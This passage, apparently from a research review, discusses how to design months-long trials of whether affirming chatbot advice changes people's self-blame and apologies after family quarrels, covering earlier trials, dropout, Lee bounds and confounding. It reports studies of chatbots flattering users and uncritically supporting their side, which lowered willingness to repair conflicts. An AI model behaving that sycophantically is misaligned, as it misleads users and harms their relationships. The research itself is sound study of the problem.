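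| Time spent with other people | Whether they discussed the quarrel with anyone, whether they apologised, and whether the other person confirms it |
| Major life events | New quarrels, and how each person behaved in them |

Researchers need at least three surveys to separate stable differences between people from temporary ones. Usami notes that models which also separate out measurement error need at least four and may need around ten to give stable results. A week of diary entries with each survey would help, because researchers could average each person's answers over several quarrels.

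Nobody knows how quickly any effect on blame appears or fades, so researchers could randomly assign participants to surveys two, six or twelve weeks apart. If heavy use of AI advice predicted lower self-blame after two weeks but not after twelve, the effect would probably be short-lived. If it predicted fewer apologies only after twelve weeks, that effect would more likely have developed slowly.

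Researchers should also preregister their main outcome and statistical model. Folk and Dunn got different answers from two measures of much the same thing, and self-blame and apologies are less alike than those two measures were. If self-blame fell while apologies stayed the same, researchers who chose their main outcome after seeing the data could report either harm or no effect.

Surveys should keep following people who stop using the chatbot, because their later answers could show whether a change in self-blame lasts after the advice stops. In the second Character.AI survey, 108 of the 439 respondents had stopped using the chatbots.

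## What have experiments lasting days or weeks found?

Researchers have run experiments on AI use that lasted from five days to eight weeks, but none tracked blame, apologies or repair. In the closest one, people who received three weeks of affirming advice became slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than people who received neutral advice, but the two groups' ratings of themselves did not detectably differ. Other trials show how often people say they follow AI advice, what happens when they give AI up, and how large a trial lasting months would have to be.

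### Three weeks of affirming advice

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 participants in four groups of about 340: sycophantic chatbot, neutral chatbot, challenging chatbot and no chatbot. People with a chatbot talked to it four times a week, for 7 to 20 turns, about a topic they chose from a list of 16. The group without a chatbot only answered surveys at the start and end.

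The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Difference in the sycophantic group (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Preference for close others over AI as advisers | 0.19 weaker | Yes |
| Time spent with others | 0.03 lower | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
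| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 higher | No (p = 0.08) |

People in the sycophantic group still preferred friends and family as advisers, but their preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than the neutral group's. This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. It may partly reflect how much people liked the study chatbot rather than AI advice in general, because the weekly question asked about the chatbot each person was using.

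The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction (5.51 points against 5.70) to other people comparing poorly with the chatbot. In the neutral group, people felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. A worse opinion of the people they had quarrelled with is a less likely explanation, because the separate experiment with 1,099 people found no significant effect on blame. But satisfaction was an exploratory outcome. With 340 people per group, effects much smaller than 0.2 would rarely have reached significance, so those that did may be overestimates.

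Three weeks of affirmation had no detectable effect on the two measures closest to moral self-perception: intellectual humility (readiness to accept that one might be wrong) and rating oneself above average. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the p-values, are roughly −0.1 to 0.1 for humility and −0.05 to 0.17 for self-ratings. Affirmation therefore probably didn't raise self-ratings by as much as 0.2, but it could have raised them by 0.1.

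These measures are also more general than the question about blame. Hanna could accept that she is often wrong and still feel sure that she was right about Paul. The comparison with people one knows is closer to her case, because if she decides she is more reasonable than someone, it is more likely to be her brother than the average person. The interval for this comparison runs from about −0.01 to 0.23, which makes it a good candidate for a longer and larger trial.

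The researchers cleared the chat history after every conversation, and people could change topic each time, so the trial tested repeated affirmation on various topics rather than ongoing advice about one family quarrel.

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analysed 95,000 messages from 1,015 people in a three-week trial of sycophantic AI, apparently the one already described. They counted how often people asked the AI for a judgement or decision on a personal question, such as "Is Paul being unfair?" but not "How might Paul see this?" People with the sycophantic chatbot made more of these requests, though the trend over time was similar in all groups. If affirmation leads Hanna to ask for verdicts instead of other points of view, she will hear less about Paul's reasons.

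The same paper describes 52 people who donated their chat histories, about 140,000 messages. Over time, the donors asked for a judgement or decision in a growing share of their personal questions, and they underestimated how often they did this. Without a comparison group, the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbots' replies had caused the rise.

### Do people act on the advice?

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults hold a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then questioned them again two to three weeks later. Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot had safety instructions, whether it gave concrete suggestions and whether it knew personal details about the user.

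At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had received personal advice said they had followed it, as did 70.5% of those who had talked about relationships. The share who followed the advice was 77.7% when the chatbot knew personal details and 73.6% when it did not. Even among people whose problems counted as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

These figures don't show how much the advice changed what people did. In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and some people in both groups would have done the same thing anyway. Suppose a chatbot advises 100 people in Hanna's position to ring their brother, and 76 do. If 60 would have rung without the advice, it changed the behaviour of only 16. The hobby group can't be used to estimate how many would have rung anyway, because trying a new recipe is not the same as ringing an angry brother. Researchers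 would need to take two groups with similar quarrels, advise only one to apologise, and count the apologies in both.

All these answers were also self-reported, and someone who has promised a researcher to follow advice may not want to admit ignoring it.

The evidence is mixed on whether sycophantic chatbots make people more likely to act on their advice. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people with the sycophantic chatbot had stronger intentions to act on its advice than those with other chatbots. Luettgau and colleagues found no link between how sycophantic the chatbot had been overall and whether people later followed its advice. When they looked at separate kinds of sycophancy, people who had received more flattery were more likely to follow the advice. But they did this analysis after seeing the data, and they hadn't assigned flattery at random, so people who seek compliments may also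 be more inclined to follow advice.

Well-being was slightly lower right after people talked to the chatbot about personal problems than after they talked to it about hobbies. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up, so talking about problems had no measurable lasting benefit over talking about hobbies. The advice may still have had a lasting effect on people's relationships, which the researchers didn't measure separately.

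### Five days of relationship advice

The trial in *Tailored to you* was shorter than the one by Ibrahim and colleagues but focused entirely on relationships. Researchers at Google DeepMind had people talk to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days, and analysed the answers of the 992 who finished. The daily topics included setting boundaries and repairing a strained relationship. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations in one group, a profile based on a long survey in another, and no prior information about the user in a third.

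In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it as more competent and useful. Personalisation did not detectably change how quickly this happened. It may still matter over a longer period, because five days of summaries contain far less information than Hanna's chatbot would have by June.

After the five days, people whose chatbot either had no personal information or remembered earlier conversations felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. People whose chatbot used the survey profile showed no such drop. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that uses survey data seems more like a machine and so less of a substitute for a person. This is a guess, and the survey group differed most clearly from the group without personalisation in how comfortable they felt asking experts (d = 0.29), not friends.

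Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about differences between the three groups. Everyone in this trial used a chatbot, so changes that occurred in all three groups could have come from the conversations, from answering the same questions every day, or from something else that happened that week.

Even that comparison can be hard to interpret. On the first day, the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember, yet its users were already less inclined to take its advice than users of the ordinary chatbot were to take theirs (d = −0.35). The difference may have come from the instructions to personalise its replies, which the ordinary chatbot didn't have. Researchers who want to test whether memory makes flattery more powerful should give both chatbots the same instructions and give only one of them memories.

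### A month of daily conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results of the 28-day ChatGPT trial with 981 people. The researchers assigned participants to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants had to talk for at least five minutes a day. The average was 5.3 minutes, and individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28.

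People who talked longer each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for where they started on these measures. This is the trial's best-known result, but it is weaker evidence than an experimental result because participants chose how long to talk. For example, someone whose partner moved out in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more.

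Comparisons between the assigned groups are stronger evidence, and they showed small differences. At equal talking time, people assigned personal topics scored 0.03 points higher on a 1-to-4 loneliness scale than people who chose their own topics, but they were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

Comparing the groups "at equal talking time" also creates a problem, because the assignment changed how long people talked. Those with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day and those with text for 4.4. If long conversations make people lonelier, adjusting for time removes that part of the voice's effect. The adjustment also compares people who may differ in other ways, such as an unusually talkative text user and an average voice user. A trial on flattery would face the same problem if Hanna talked longer to a chatbot that agreed with her. Its main analysis should compare everyone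 in each assigned group, however long they talked, and treat talking time as a separate outcome.

This trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell over the month, but participants spent less time with other people, and the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked whether people had sent messages to ChatGPT from other devices. The control group went one day without AI, rather than none, partly so that both groups would feel they were in the same kind of study.

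Compared with the control group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations. They felt more supported (0.10) and met people in person more often (0.18). The difference in daily social contact grew during the two weeks. Satisfaction with social interactions rose by 0.14, just short of statistical significance. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16.

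Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked AI. This matters for Hanna because she could lose honest listeners without discussing Paul with a chatbot. If she asked AI for help with small things instead of her husband, she would have fewer occasions to mention the missed appointment to him.

The experiment doesn't show how affirming advice affects people, because only 3.2% of participants' conversations were about relationships and personal reflection. If Zhao and colleagues had measured self-blame and found that it rose without AI, the cause could have been the lack of flattery, more talks with friends, or trouble at work without the usual help.

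Removing AI for a short time also works worst for detecting the most lasting effects. Suppose years of advice have shifted Hanna's judgement by 0.5 standard deviations, and without AI she would keep 90% of the remaining shift each week. After two weeks, she would still have a shift of 0.41, so comparing her with people who kept using AI would show a difference of only 0.09. If she kept 50% each week, the difference would be 0.38. Researchers could therefore mistake a large, lasting effect for a small one. To avoid this, they would have to remove the AI for months or keep surveying people long after the start.

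### What the different designs estimate

These trials can appear to contradict one another because researchers assigned different things. Applied to Hanna, they would answer the following questions:

| What researchers assign | Question about Hanna | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| A style of advice | Does she judge herself differently with an affirming chatbot than with a neutral one? | Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophantic and neutral groups |
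| Use of a chatbot | Does she judge herself differently if she takes her problems to a chatbot than if she doesn't? | Ibrahim and colleagues, chatbot groups and group without one |
| A topic | Does it matter whether she discusses personal problems or something else? | Luettgau and colleagues; Fang and colleagues |
| What the chatbot knows | Does it matter whether the chatbot remembers Paul? | *Tailored to you* |
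| Removal of AI | What changes if she gives up AI for everything? | Zhao and colleagues |

Trials that compare chatbot styles can give different results from trials that compare using AI with giving it up. An affirming chatbot could lower Hanna's self-blame compared with a neutral one, while giving up AI made no difference because her sister-in-law flattered her instead. Or all chatbots, even neutral ones, could lower self-blame by letting people tell their side without interruption. A trial that compared only styles would then find no difference, even though the chatbots had changed how everyone judged themselves.

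A trial on blame needs a group that uses no chatbot as well as a group that uses a neutral one. Another group that writes about its quarrels in a private journal on the same schedule would also help. If the journal writers and the neutral chatbot's users changed by the same amount, the writing probably caused the change. If only the chatbot users changed, the chatbot's replies probably caused it.

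### When people don't choose the chatbot

In most of these trials, researchers told people to talk to a chatbot, whereas Hanna decides for herself every Sunday. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested how much that decision matters. In two experiments, they asked people whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a stranger, then assigned one of the two at random, so only some got the partner they wanted. The conversations lasted five minutes, and the analysis included 944 people.

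People who had chosen the AI were 1.2 points more satisfied when they got it than when they got a person. People who had chosen a person did not generally rate the AI more highly than a human partner. When a language model graded the transcripts, the AI's empathy scores were no different for people who had wanted the AI than for people who hadn't. The difference in satisfaction therefore seems to come from how people reacted to the replies.

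But being assigned to talk to an AI or a person changed later preferences in both groups. Among people who had talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Talking to the AI made this choice more likely even among people who had at first wanted a human. However, the human in the study was a stranger, while Hanna's alternative to AI is her husband.

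The paper also covers the 28-day trial by Fang and colleagues, so the two publications don't provide independent evidence about a month of use. Among people who could talk about anything they liked, the share who would choose AI for personal matters also rose, from 24.9% to 34.4%, almost as much as among people given personal topics. This suggests the change doesn't depend on researchers telling people what to confide.

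These results bear on what a trial of assigned advice can estimate. Suppose a quarter of people would take their quarrels to a chatbot without any prompting. Affirming advice lowers self-blame by 8 points in this quarter and by 2 points in everyone else, who find the chatbot less convincing. If researchers assign the advice to all kinds of people, they will find an average effect of 3.5 points:

0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5

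That figure would be right for a company about to add an advice feature that everyone will use, but it would be less than half the effect on people like Hanna. It could also overstate the effect on people who seek out a chatbot, because they may already feel in the right, and affirmation would then change their view less than other people's. Researchers can check for both errors by asking about preferences before they assign conditions, as Shi and colleagues did, and reporting the effect separately for people who would have chosen AI.

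A trial can also assign the AI's style and let people choose when they talk to it and what about. This is closer to ordinary life, but many participants may never have a relevant conversation. Five weeks into the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people assigned to covert persuasion. The researchers then gave all groups an economics news story and suggested topics for conversation, which raised the share to 60%. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks.

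The effect of being in the persuasion group was 0.034 standard deviations. If the assignment did nothing to people who never saw the topic, the average effect on those who did was larger:

0.034 / 0.60 = 0.057

Researchers should report both figures in a trial on quarrels. They should not calculate the second by simply dropping people who had no relevant conversations, because the chatbot's style may affect who comes back to talk about a quarrel.

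Velez and colleagues also had people use their chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. Over those weeks, average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. A trial lasting months could do the same, so that Hanna would already be used to the chatbot when its style changed.

### How many people a trial would need

A common rule gives the number of people needed in each of two groups:

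n per group ≈ 16 / d²

The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect at 80%. Because d is squared, researchers need four times as many people to detect an effect half the size.

| Effect (d) | People per group at the end | Recruits per group if 20% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 180 | 220 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 500 |
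| 0.1 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 8,000 |

Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect effects of 0.3, as did *Tailored to you*. These trials were large enough for that, but the effects that matter here may be smaller. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial would have missed a d of 0.1 more than half the time.

Following two groups of 2,000 people for half a year would be expensive. At $12 an hour, the median rate in Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 26 weekly conversations of 20 minutes would cost $104 per person, or more than $400,000 in total. That excludes the cost of surveys, staff and the journal-writing group that would be the neutral group's counterpart.

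Researchers need fewer people if they measure each person at the start. If starting scores correlate with final scores at ρ, they need only 1 − ρ² times as many people, so a correlation of 0.7 cuts 1,600 to about 820. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) had a recruitment target of 220 people in total to detect a d of 0.30 in how much distress changed, although the simple rule gives about 360. The smaller total is enough only if starting distress predicts later distress well.

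A single starting measurement helps less with blame, because a person's self-blame for one quarrel is a poor guide to their self-blame for the next. Averaging each person's answers over several quarrels helps more. Suppose stable differences between people explain 30% of the variance in self-blame, which is within the range McCullough and Hoyt found for reactions to being hurt. If each participant reports ten quarrels, the variance of the average is 37% of the variance of a single answer (0.30 + 0.70 / 10). A trial could then detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations of a single answer with about 590 people per group instead of 1,600. This assumes that the advice affects self-blame equally in all ten quarrels. If the effect grows over time, researchers should average only the later ones.

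To test whether advice affects people who blame themselves too much differently from people who blame themselves too little, researchers need about four times as many participants as they would to detect an overall effect of the same size. If the two kinds of people are equally common and the advice's effects on them differ by 0.2, they need 1,600 participants per group.

### Is it right to assign flattering advice for months?

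Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which uncritical support could do real harm. That choice makes an effect easier to find, but it would make a longer trial harder to justify. Over six months, some participants will consider leaving a partner or cutting off a parent, and researchers would have given some of them a chatbot that supports whatever they are inclined to do.

Suppose 1,600 people each have one quarrel a week for 26 weeks, and affirming advice leads them to apologise after 45% of quarrels instead of 50%. The trial would prevent about 2,080 apologies, each owed to someone like Paul, who never agreed to take part and may not know that the trial exists.

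On the other hand, companies already give such advice to millions of people without studying how it affects their relationships. If the effect were the same, a million users would make 1.3 million fewer apologies in half a year. Researchers can also argue that they don't know which chatbot is better, which is the usual condition for randomly assigning treatments in medicine. People who blame themselves too much might do better with the affirming one. But there is already some evidence, because in the live chat reported by Cheng and colleagues, people were less willing to repair a real conflict after one affirming conversation than after a critical one.

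Telling participants about the risk would respect their right to decide, but it may not protect them. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a warning about flattery and its harms did not detectably change how people judged their conflicts. This suggests that researchers could tell participants at the start that their chatbot might agree with them too readily, without spoiling the experiment. It also means that researchers remain responsible for what happens to participants, even if they consent.

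Review boards at Yale and Columbia judged the experiment by Velez and colleagues exempt from full review, although a chatbot covertly argued with people for eight weeks. This is a weak precedent for studying AI advice on personal conflicts, because a slightly changed opinion on basic income has few immediate consequences, whereas such advice could lead someone to send a brother a message they can't take back.

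Earlier trials used safeguards that a longer trial could adopt. Luettgau and colleagues limited people to one conversation, partly on ethical grounds, told them to treat the advice with caution, and had software replace harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (about 1%) would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. If the risk were the same in one unfiltered conversation a week, about 22% of people would see such a reply within 26 weeks, so a long trial would need a filter even more than a short one.

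*Tailored to you* began with a two-day pilot with 119 people. The chatbot sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, so the researchers changed its instructions before the main trial. After the trial, they told participants which version they had used and let them have their data deleted. In a trial lasting months, an explanation at the end would come too late for someone who had broken off a friendship in the second month.

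A longer trial would need an independent board that could stop it early, for example if more relationships ended in the affirming group. The trial should also exclude people in violent relationships from the start. If the board checked the data five times, using the usual 5% threshold each time, it would have about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Stricter thresholds solve this, but the board would then take longer to notice a real harm.

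The most defensible design may be to reduce flattery instead of adding it. Researchers could recruit people who already discuss their quarrels with an affirming chatbot, then randomly assign half of them to a more neutral version and let the rest keep the one they have. The trial would not expose anyone to more flattery than before. It would have the same weakness as removing AI, since a lasting change in judgement might take months to fade. It could also harm some people who relied on the affirmation to get through a bad period. But it would test a change that companies could make.

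## How do dropout and confounding mislead, and what can be done?

AI advice can look harmless if the people it harms drop out of the study. Confounding can make it look harmful, because people may seek advice when their relationships are already going badly. Random assignment prevents this confounding but not the error from dropout. Statistical corrections exist for both, but each depends on an assumption that the data can't confirm. Researchers therefore do better to keep people in the study and record what else is happening in their lives.

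### Who leaves

Some people will leave a long trial because of the advice itself. If researchers assign half the participants a challenging chatbot, those who hate criticism may quit within weeks. The people who stay will be better at taking criticism and might have apologised readily with any chatbot, so criticism would seem to produce more apologies than it does. A sycophantic chatbot would probably keep more of the users who dislike criticism, since Cheng and colleagues found that affirmation made people keener to keep using the model.

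Some people drop out of studies in which an AI argues with them, though annoyance may not be the reason. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports two experiments on conspiracy beliefs. In the second, 5.1% of people in the standard AI treatment dropped out, compared with 0.8% of those who received a single message. But 8 of that experiment's 26 dropouts left after a technical failure. In the first experiment, dropout was no higher in a version labelled "adversarial" than in the standard one.

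Other participants will drop out because their relationship has ended. Someone whose partner has moved out may have no quarrels to report and may find a weekly question about apologies painful. If flattering advice contributed to the breakup, the trial would miss the worst outcome when that person dropped out. Researchers should record the end of a relationship as a separate outcome and offer a short survey to people who no longer have quarrels to report.

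People who stop using AI may also assume that the study no longer concerns them. In the Character.AI panel, Zhang and colleagues kept people who had quit the chatbots in the main analysis and recorded their use as zero. People who used the chatbots less intensively at the start were more likely to quit, so a sample without the quitters would have overrepresented heavy users.

### How many people stay

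Most people finish studies that last a few weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 183 people in a chatbot group and a control group for three weeks, and 155 finished. The table compares this with studies described earlier. The percentages have slightly different bases because some studies count only people who completed a first session.

| Study | Time covered | Share who stayed |
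|---|---|---|
| *Tailored to you* | 5 days | 90% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | 84% with a chatbot, 90% without |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 3 weeks | 85% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 91% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 5 weeks | 71% |
| Zhang and colleagues | About a year | 37% |

If the chatbot groups in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues had kept losing people at the same rate, only 23% would have remained after 26 weeks. The real figure would probably be higher, because people tend to drop out early. In the companion chatbot trial, only 3 of the 28 people who dropped out did so in the third week.

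Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in dropout between conditions (chi-squared 2.05, p = 0.36). Those values fit a comparison of three groups, not four, so the test apparently covered only the three chatbots. If the four groups were about the same size, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the 84% and 90% completion rates less than one time in a hundred. But the two rates measure different things, because people with a chatbot had to complete all 12 sessions to count, while people without one only had to answer two surveys.

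A non-significant test for differences in dropout is weak evidence that the groups dropped out at similar rates. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with voice conversations, the final analysis left out 29% of the 870 people who had passed the first attention check. The paper reported "no evidence of differential attrition" because the p-value was 0.064, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. It would be more informative to report the dropout rate in each group and calculate how much the differences could change the results.

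The group with the easier task can still lose more people. Zhao and colleagues asked their control group to give up AI for one day, partly to keep dropout similar in the two groups, but only 74% of them completed the final survey, compared with 86% of those who gave up AI for two weeks. Money may explain the gap, since people could earn $80 for abstaining for two weeks but only $5.71 for one day. A trial of different chatbots could avoid this problem by paying everyone the same.

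Most of the dropout in the Character.AI panel occurred because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website through which the researchers had recruited them, and couldn't be reached. Of the roughly 478 people who remained, 439 (92%) came back. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use than those who didn't, and 52% of them were single, compared with 41% of the original sample. A study of quarrels between partners has to retain people in relationships, so it would need participants' consent to contact them by another route. That may mean recruiting them somewhere other than an anonymous survey site.

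### What the usual corrections assume

The simplest correction is *inverse probability weighting*, which gives more weight to remaining participants who resemble those who left. Suppose 100 people start a study on good terms with their relative and 100 on bad terms. In the first group, 90 stay and apologise for 60% of their offences. In the second, 60 stay and apologise for 30%. The average among the 150 who stayed is 48%. If researchers weight each remaining person in the first group by 100/90 and each in the second by 100/60, the average falls to 45%.

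That figure is right if the people who left behaved like stayers who had started on similar terms. But if the 40 who left the second group had broken off contact and apologised for only 10% of their offences, the true average would be 41%, and researchers couldn't tell this from the answers people gave at the start. Kirk and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both repeated analyses with weights and got similar results. This suggests that the differences they measured didn't distort their findings, but unmeasured differences still could have.

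*Full-information maximum likelihood* uses every answer people gave before they left. It finds the values of the statistical model that make all the recorded answers most likely, without filling in the missing ones. If Hanna's self-blame fell over ten weeks before she left, those ten weeks would still contribute to the estimate. Ibrahim and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both used this method. It assumes that answers are *missing at random*, which means that people with the same recorded answers are equally likely to leave, whatever they would have said next. That assumption would fail if Hanna left in week 11 because Paul had stopped speaking to her that week.

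Zhang and colleagues used the *Heckman correction*, mentioned earlier for donated chat histories. It combines one equation for whether people return with another for the outcome, and estimates how strongly the unexplained parts of the two are related. To do this reliably, researchers need a variable that affects whether people return but has no separate link to the outcome. For this purpose, Zhang and colleagues included the number of tasks people had previously completed on Prolific. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with roughly double the odds of returning. But people who complete many paid tasks may also be short of money or company, so the number could be separately related to well-being.

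In a trial, researchers could create a better predictor of who returns for the final survey by offering randomly chosen participants $30 instead of $10 to complete it. The larger payment should bring more people back, and who is offered it doesn't depend on how much they blame themselves.

### How far could the missing people change the result?

Researchers can also calculate the range of results that the missing people might have produced. Lee (2008) developed such a method in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* to study Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. The government assigned places at random, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme affected who had a job. A study of apologies has the same difficulty, because Hanna can apologise to Paul only while they are in touch.

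*Lee bounds* work by trimming the group that kept more people. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 90% of people without a chatbot stayed, compared with 84.3% of those with one. Suppose that everyone who stayed with a chatbot would also have stayed without one. Then some of the people who stayed in the group without a chatbot would have left if they had been given one. Their share of that group is:

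1 − 84.3 / 90 = 0.063

Researchers don't know who these people are, so they consider both extremes, removing either the 6.3% with the highest scores or, instead, the 6.3% with the lowest. If scores follow a bell curve, this moves the group's average by about 0.13 standard deviations in either direction. If the people with a chatbot blamed themselves less by 0.10 standard deviations, the possible effect would range from 0.23 less self-blame to 0.03 more, before allowing for chance. A retention gap of six points is therefore enough to leave the direction of a 0.10 effect in doubt. To keep the shift below 0.05, the gap would have to be under two points.

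The same calculation for the deactivation experiment trims 13.5% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks and moves their average by about 0.25 in either direction, compared with a reported effect on loneliness of 0.10. This is a worst case that ignores the earlier surveys many dropouts completed, but it shows how much the result depends on the assumption behind the researchers' corrections.

The width of the bounds depends on the difference in retention between the groups, not on how many people are missing overall. In week 90 of the Job Corps study, wages were missing for about 54% of people, but Lee could still estimate the effect at between 4.2% and 4.3% because nearly equal shares of the two groups had jobs. When an effect is large, the bounds can also exclude zero even after heavy trimming. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI,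 found that the treatment lowered scores on one task by 4.96, and trimming 24% of the control group gave a range from −7.01 to −3.34. On a second task, the estimate was a gain of 0.77, but trimming 29% gave a range from −1.58 to 1.90, so the direction of the effect was uncertain.

Good starting measurements narrow the range. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) shows that, under certain conditions, the range's width is proportional to the part of the outcome that starting characteristics don't explain. If self-blame at the start correlated at 0.7 with self-blame at the end, the shift of 0.13 would shrink to about 0.09. But researchers also need those measurements for people who drop out. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) used Lee bounds and found that unequal dropout couldn't reverse its main results. The researchers couldn't narrow the bounds,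 because 86 of the 91 dropouts had withdrawn through Prolific, which then hid their demographic details. Researchers studying blame should therefore collect starting answers themselves, before assigning anyone to a chatbot, and ask permission to keep them.

The method's main assumption is that the treatment affects everyone's decision to stay in the same direction. This is doubtful when two chatbots differ in how flattering they are. Suppose that people who start out sure they are right enjoy affirmation, while people with doubts find it hollow:

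| | Stay with affirming chatbot | Stay with neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Sure they are right at the start | 90% | 80% |
| Doubtful at the start | 80% | 90% |
| Everyone, if the two kinds are equally common | 85% | 85% |

Total dropout is the same in both groups, so the standard method trims nobody and gives a single number instead of a range. But the affirming group now has more people who were sure of themselves from the start. Semenova solves this by trimming separately for each kind of person. Here, researchers would remove 11% of the fuller group in each row, which moves each average by about 0.21 standard deviations. This works only if the questions asked at the start identify which way each person will react. Semenova found that the single-direction assumption failed even for Job Corps.

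Finding the people who left is better than any of these methods. As Lee points out, more intensive data collection can solve non-response. Researchers could choose a quarter of the dropouts at random, offer each $50 for a five-minute survey, and count each answer four times. If 400 people had left a trial, this would cost at most $5,000. Researchers would also learn whether people left because they were bored or because they had stopped speaking to a family member.

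### When a quarrel is both a cause and an effect

*Confounding* occurs when a third factor influences both the advice people get and the outcome. It is hardest to handle when that factor changes over time and is itself affected by earlier advice. A serious quarrel may lead Hanna to ask the chatbot for advice and also make her feel guilty. But the quarrel may have happened because the chatbot persuaded her in March that she owed Paul no apology.

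Suppose a panel study has 1,600 participants, and half of them happen to ask a chatbot for advice in March. Because the advice discourages apologies, 75% of those who asked have a serious quarrel in April, compared with 25% of the others. In May, 75% of those who quarrelled use the chatbot, as do 25% of those who didn't. At the end of May, everyone rates from 0 to 100 how much they blame themselves for the state of their relationship. Each month of advice lowers this score by 10 points, and a serious quarrel raises it by 20.

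The table shows the people who used the chatbot in both months or in neither.

| Chatbot use | Quarrel in April | People | Average self-blame | Weight | People after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both months | Yes | 450 | 60 | 1.33 | 600 |
| Both months | No | 50 | 40 | 4 | 200 |
| Neither month | Yes | 50 | 80 | 4 | 200 |
| Neither month | No | 450 | 60 | 1.33 | 600 |

If researchers ignore the quarrels, they will find an average self-blame score of 58 among people who used the chatbot in both months and 62 among those who never used it. This 4-point gap understates the chatbot's effect. Nearly all the regular users had quarrelled, partly because people turn to the chatbot after quarrels, and their guilt from those quarrels offset much of the drop in self-blame.

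If researchers adjust for quarrels by comparing people who quarrelled only with others who quarrelled, they will find a gap of 20 points, which overestimates the total effect. The March advice caused some of the quarrels, so the guilt from those quarrels is part of the advice's effect, and the adjustment removes it.

The true difference is 10 points. Two months of advice directly lowers self-blame by 20 points, but it also raises the share of people who quarrel from 25% to 75%, which adds 10 points back.

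Adjusting for quarrels can also create a difference between chatbot users and non-users, even if the two groups were alike at the start. Some people who quarrelled in April did so because of the chatbot's advice, and others because they have a bad-tempered brother. Among those who quarrelled, the people who didn't use the chatbot in March would therefore have worse-tempered brothers, on average, than those who did. This makes the comparison unfair if a brother's temper also affects self-blame.

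In 2000, the epidemiologist James Robins and colleagues described *marginal structural models* as a way to handle this kind of problem. Instead of holding quarrels constant, researchers weight people according to how unusual their chatbot use was in the circumstances:

weight = 1 / probability of the person's actual use, given their history

Of the people who quarrelled, 75% then used the chatbot, so each of them gets a weight of 1/0.75, or 1.33. The 25% who didn't use it each get a weight of 1/0.25, or 4. After weighting, quarrels no longer predict who uses the chatbot in May. But the March users are still more likely to have quarrelled (75%, compared with 25% of the others), so the effect of the March advice on quarrels remains. The weighted averages are 55 and 65, which gives the correct difference of 10 points.

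In the example, chance determined who used the chatbot in March. In a real panel, researchers would calculate a weight for every month and multiply the weights together. They could also multiply by the dropout weights described earlier, since leaving the study depends on a person's history too.

The method works only if researchers have recorded everything that affects both chatbot use and self-blame. If Hanna turns to the chatbot when she has slept badly, and bad sleep makes her feel guilty, a study that records only quarrels will still give the wrong answer. The method also requires that people in similar circumstances differ in whether they use the chatbot. If everyone who quarrelled used it, the study would have no data on people who quarrelled and didn't.

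Long studies make the second requirement harder to meet. If Hanna did what only a quarter of similar people do in each of six months, she would count as 4,096 people. Researchers can reduce such weights by accounting for how often people with the same earlier chatbot use make each choice, and by capping the weights. But a cap brings back some of the error that the weights removed.

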